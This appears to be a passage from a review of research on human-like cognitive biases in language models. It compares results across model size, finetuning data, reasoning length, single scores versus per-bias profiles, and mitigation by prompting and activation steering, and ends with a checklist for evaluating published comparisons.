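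| Parameters | Average of eight biases | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 43% | 56% | 30% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 56% | 13% | 47% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| 7 billion | 61% | 58% | 36% | 47% |
| 14 billion | 66% | 70% | 37% | 39% |
| 32 billion | 69% | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| 72 billion | 69% | 76% | 56% | 41% |

The average stops rising at 32 billion parameters, but the individual biases change with size in different ways. Anchoring hardly changes until 14 billion and then keeps improving. Representativeness, which here means guessing people's jobs and other traits from stereotypes, is worse in the three largest models than in the four smallest.

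The paper concludes that the gains level off above 32 billion parameters, but the evidence is weak. Only five of the 45 models are known to be larger, and all five have 70 to 72 billion. The paper also reports that 56% of the improvement occurs below 32 billion, which leaves 44% above it.

Its headline figure for size is also hard to interpret. The abstract states that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion describes a reduction of up to 39.5%. The number is probably the gap between the worst model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (57.3), and the best, OpenAI's o4-mini (17.8). Those models have different developers and training, and only o4-mini is a reasoning model, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

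Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between size and bias. The two studies' results differ most for Llama 3.2 1B, which had the lowest bias magnitude of the 20 models in the Munich benchmark but the second-lowest resistance of the 45 models in the later study.

The scoring methods can explain this. Under the Munich benchmark's paired scoring, a model that barely follows the question can appear unbiased. The resistance score has no control version, so it counts biased answers whatever their cause, and a weak model can give many of them by misunderstanding the question. Testers can reduce both problems by adding similar questions without the feature suspected of causing bias, and comparing only the models that answer those competently.

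Larger models may also be more rational on some kinds of question and less rational on others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. Ten questions were about beliefs and had a rational answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. The other six were about preferences, such as choices between gambles. On these, the large Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer four times, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three times, and the older Claude 2 once. A single average over all 16 questions would hide both trends. But the questions are well known, so the larger models may have remembered more of the published answers.

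### Pretraining and finetuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Finetuning then teaches it to follow instructions, using far fewer examples. Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of these stages by swapping the finetuning data of two open models, a method they call cross-tuning.

The researchers finetuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had originally used Tulu-2, and T5's had used Flan. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. Models finetuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the finetuning data causes them, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if pretraining does.

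The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as one list, or bias vector, and measured how well the lists fell into groups. Their main measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by finetuning data, and 0.014 at random. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had finetuned also grouped more clearly by pretraining than by finetuning data.

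Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the choice of finetuning data, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models from different groups were on average only 12% farther apart than models from the same group. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the "pretraining" effect includes the effects of all differences between the original models.

Finetuning can still bring out a bias that hardly showed before. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before its original finetuning to −0.32 afterwards, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50.

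Some of the differences between models come from randomness in training. Certain biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 with those of the original finetuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of the original T5, though the researchers' lower-compute finetuning method may account for part of the mismatch. A tester usually has only one released version of each model, so more sampling can't remove this variation. A small gap between two models may therefore be weak evidence about their developers' methods.

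Models built on the same base also aren't fully independent evidence. In the 45-model study, 23 models belong to the Qwen and Llama families or are built on them, so the study's general trends partly reflect those two families.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Kraishan tested this question directly. The study used 30 items from the Munich benchmark, five for each of six biases:

- anchoring
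- framing
- loss aversion
- availability
- confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes
- escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing project

Kraishan tested seven models from four developers in 12,350 calls, comparing each reasoning model with a model that did no extended thinking. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with thinking turned off. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with sibling models, whose training also differs.

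Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. These are the averages per call:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the thinking limit eightfold increased thinking by 42% in Claude and by less than 10% in the other models. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's limits into a general effort setting, and nothing enforced the limits for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A study that recorded only the requested limits could have reported results for long reasoning that the models never did.

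Reasoning didn't reduce bias. In all four pairs, the reasoning model had a slightly higher bias magnitude, with differences ranging from 0.015 for Qwen to 0.056 for OpenAI. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157), which could be due to chance. But the interval allows a reduction of at most 0.01 from magnitudes of roughly 0.25, so a useful reduction is unlikely on these items. The possible sign error in Kraishan's framing results doesn't affect this comparison, since magnitude ignores direction.

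However, the score could make reasoning models look more biased than they are, for two reasons. First, if thinking makes their answers more varied, the magnitude rises without any extra bias, and the study has no control-against-control baseline to show whether this happened. Second, Kraishan notes that a model that maximised its average winnings would produce the large negative scores seen on the loss-aversion items. A model that reasoned its way to the more profitable option would then look more biased.

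Within each model, bias magnitude didn't reliably fall as the number of thinking tokens rose. This is weaker evidence, because three of the four models produced thinking of almost the same length at every limit. The evidence also doesn't cover thinking beyond about 3,400 tokens.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring items. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average drop was only 0.015, compared with a typical anchoring score of 0.163, and was not significant (p = .057). Five items are too few to show whether the instruction works. Even if all five improve, a two-sided sign test, which looks only at the direction of each change, can't give a p-value below .0625. The Munich benchmark has 1,000 anchoring tests, so a larger trial would be easy to run.

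Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to mention the anchor less in their reasoning on questions with mild anchoring, which seems to suggest the opposite. But a model that relies on the anchor will naturally mention it more, so the mentions may be an effect of anchoring, not a cause. Kraishan's experiment is better evidence about cause because it added the mentions deliberately.

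### When there is an answer to work out

Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in thinking models, perhaps because a model can work out the answer to an exam question before it picks a letter. The hypothesis is therefore that reasoning reduces bias when a question has an answer that can be worked out, unlike the question of what share of a budget to spend on promoting a telephone service.

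The scores in *The Bias is in the Details* fit this well. One of its framing examples asks the model to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. A model that converts the first figure to an 89% success rate has its answer. The anchoring scenarios instead ask for facts such as the population of Florida, which a model has to recall. The table pairs ordinary models with reasoning models of the same size and family:

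| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Framing resistance | Anchoring resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 60% → 82% | 72% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 60% → 87% | 72% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 37% → 83% | 70% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 42% → 71% | 54% → 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B → DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 70% → 72% | 65% → 62% |

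Framing resistance rose by 25 points on average, while anchoring resistance rose by less than 1. Kraishan found no such benefit for framing, possibly because those items ask for a rating that has no correct value. Jhang's framing test had a computable answer, and arithmetic steps removed the gap completely.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Each pair of research proposals in *Tampered ML* had a right answer, because one proposal contained a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, yet the model had one of the most visible position effects. Evidently it could find the flaw in one order and miss it in the other. The changes on GPQA Diamond are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, although a 5-point change on a 198-question exam is only about ten answers, and some of those may be due to chance.

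*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the most direct counterexample. The researchers attached false claims of authority to wrong answers and asked reasoning models to judge the answers. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable on questions of preference but fell more on questions of fact. In one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first chose the correct answer, then switched to a wrong one that came with a citation.

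The hypothesis that reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer and be confident in it is narrower and fits more of the evidence. A model can easily convert 11% mortality into 89% survival, but on a hard chemistry question it may remain unsure after a long chain of thought, and a citation can still change its answer.

An experiment could test this by varying the question type and the reasoning setting independently. In one version of the prompt, courier A delivers 94% of parcels on time and courier B delivers 5% late. In the other, A delivers 6% late and B delivers 95% on time. The model would choose the more punctual courier in half the prompts and rate courier B from 1 to 7 in the other half. If the hypothesis is right, turning on reasoning should make the model choose B in both versions but leave a gap between its two ratings of B.

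### One score or a profile

A single bias score helps a buyer who has to pick one model, because one number is easier to use than eight. An average is also usually less noisy than the individual scores, and it stops a developer from advertising only the bias on which its model does best.

Two models can reach nearly the same average in very different ways. In *The Bias is in the Details*, o4-mini had an average resistance of 82.2% and GPT-4.1 had 82.1%.

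| Bias | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 94.1% | 81.0% | +13.1 |
| Representativeness | 71.9% | 52.7% | +19.2 |
| Prospect theory (avoiding a worthwhile gamble) | 80.6% | 75.2% | +5.4 |
| Availability | 98.2% | 96.3% | +1.9 |
| Confirmation | 97.2% | 99.2% | −2.0 |
| Anchoring | 72.1% | 78.6% | −6.5 |
| Interpretation (reading an ambiguous event as good or bad) | 77.9% | 84.7% | −6.8 |
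| Overattribution | 65.6% | 89.4% | −23.8 |

A hospital that wants help comparing success rates might give framing half the weight and split the rest equally among the other seven biases. With those weights, o4-mini would lead GPT-4.1 by 87% to 82%. A recruiter might give half the weight to overattribution, because it affects how a model interprets an applicant's behaviour in an interview. GPT-4.1 would then lead by 85% to 75%.

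Even an equal-weight average depends on which biases a benchmark's designers include, so they can unintentionally determine which model scores higher. Leaving out representativeness would put GPT-4.1 ahead, 86% to 84%, while leaving out overattribution would put o4-mini ahead, 85% to 81%.

Publishing a model's score on each bias is better than publishing only an overall score. Anyone who needs a single number can then calculate it with weights that suit the intended use, preferably chosen before seeing the results. An overall score is most defensible when the same models do well on nearly every bias, but the two models in the table show that we can't assume this.

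### Families of bias and attempts to reduce them

Grouping biases into families is a compromise between one score and a long list. *CogBias* uses four families, with one existing dataset for each. These are its results for three models under ordinary prompts:

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and status-quo bias | Shift between versions (points) | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
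| Information processing, such as framing and availability | Choices that depend on order | 30.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Social, such as stereotyping | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response, such as picking the first option | First-option rate (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

No model was best in every family of biases. Qwen2.5-72B had the smallest shift on judgment but the most order-dependent choices. The paper also ranks the families, with response biases the strongest and social biases the weakest. But a 78% first-option rate and a 5-point shift measure different things, so only values in the same row of the table can be compared.

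A family's name can also be broader than what its test measures. Framing belongs to the information-processing family, but the figures in that row measure sensitivity to order, so a developer can't use them to judge how framing affects a model.

Results for each family of biases are more useful for choosing a remedy. Instructions designed to reduce bias raised position independence in the response family by 40.5 points and accuracy in the social family by 5.9 points. They made almost no difference in the information-processing family and lowered accuracy in the judgment family by 4.4 points. Even the 40.5-point gain may not have removed position bias entirely. If the first-option rate was 78% before the instructions, the formula implies a new rate of about 42% or 58%, each about 8 points from the 50% expected by chance.

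Bini and colleagues tried a different instruction, which told the model to think of itself as a rational investor. This made its answers modestly more rational on both preference and belief questions, but adding further useful information to the instruction didn't reduce the biases.

*CogBias* also tested steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the model's activations. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%.

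That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers tried 31 strengths at three layers, or 93 settings, on 100 samples per family, and reported the settings with the best trade-offs. The best of 93 settings will usually do worse on new items. Random changes to the activations also reduced bias, and the learned directions beat these random changes by only 1.6%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

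Steering also lowered the models' average scores on 25 tests of other abilities. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than a point. Qwen2.5-72B lost 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against judgment biases, and 10.8 when they steered it against information-processing biases.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Did every model answer the same items, with the same wording, option order and answer format?
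2. Does the report give full version names and test dates?
3. Does it state how many thinking tokens each model used, as well as the limit requested?
4. How many separate items are there for each bias? Five can establish only a large or very consistent effect.
5. Does each score compare a control version with a treatment version, and is there a noise baseline?
6. How often did each model refuse or give an unreadable answer?
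7. Is there an interval for the difference between the models, based on their scores on each item?
8. Can readers see a signed score for every bias, or only an overall average?
9. If the report recommends a remedy, did the researchers check it on new items and on the model's other abilities?
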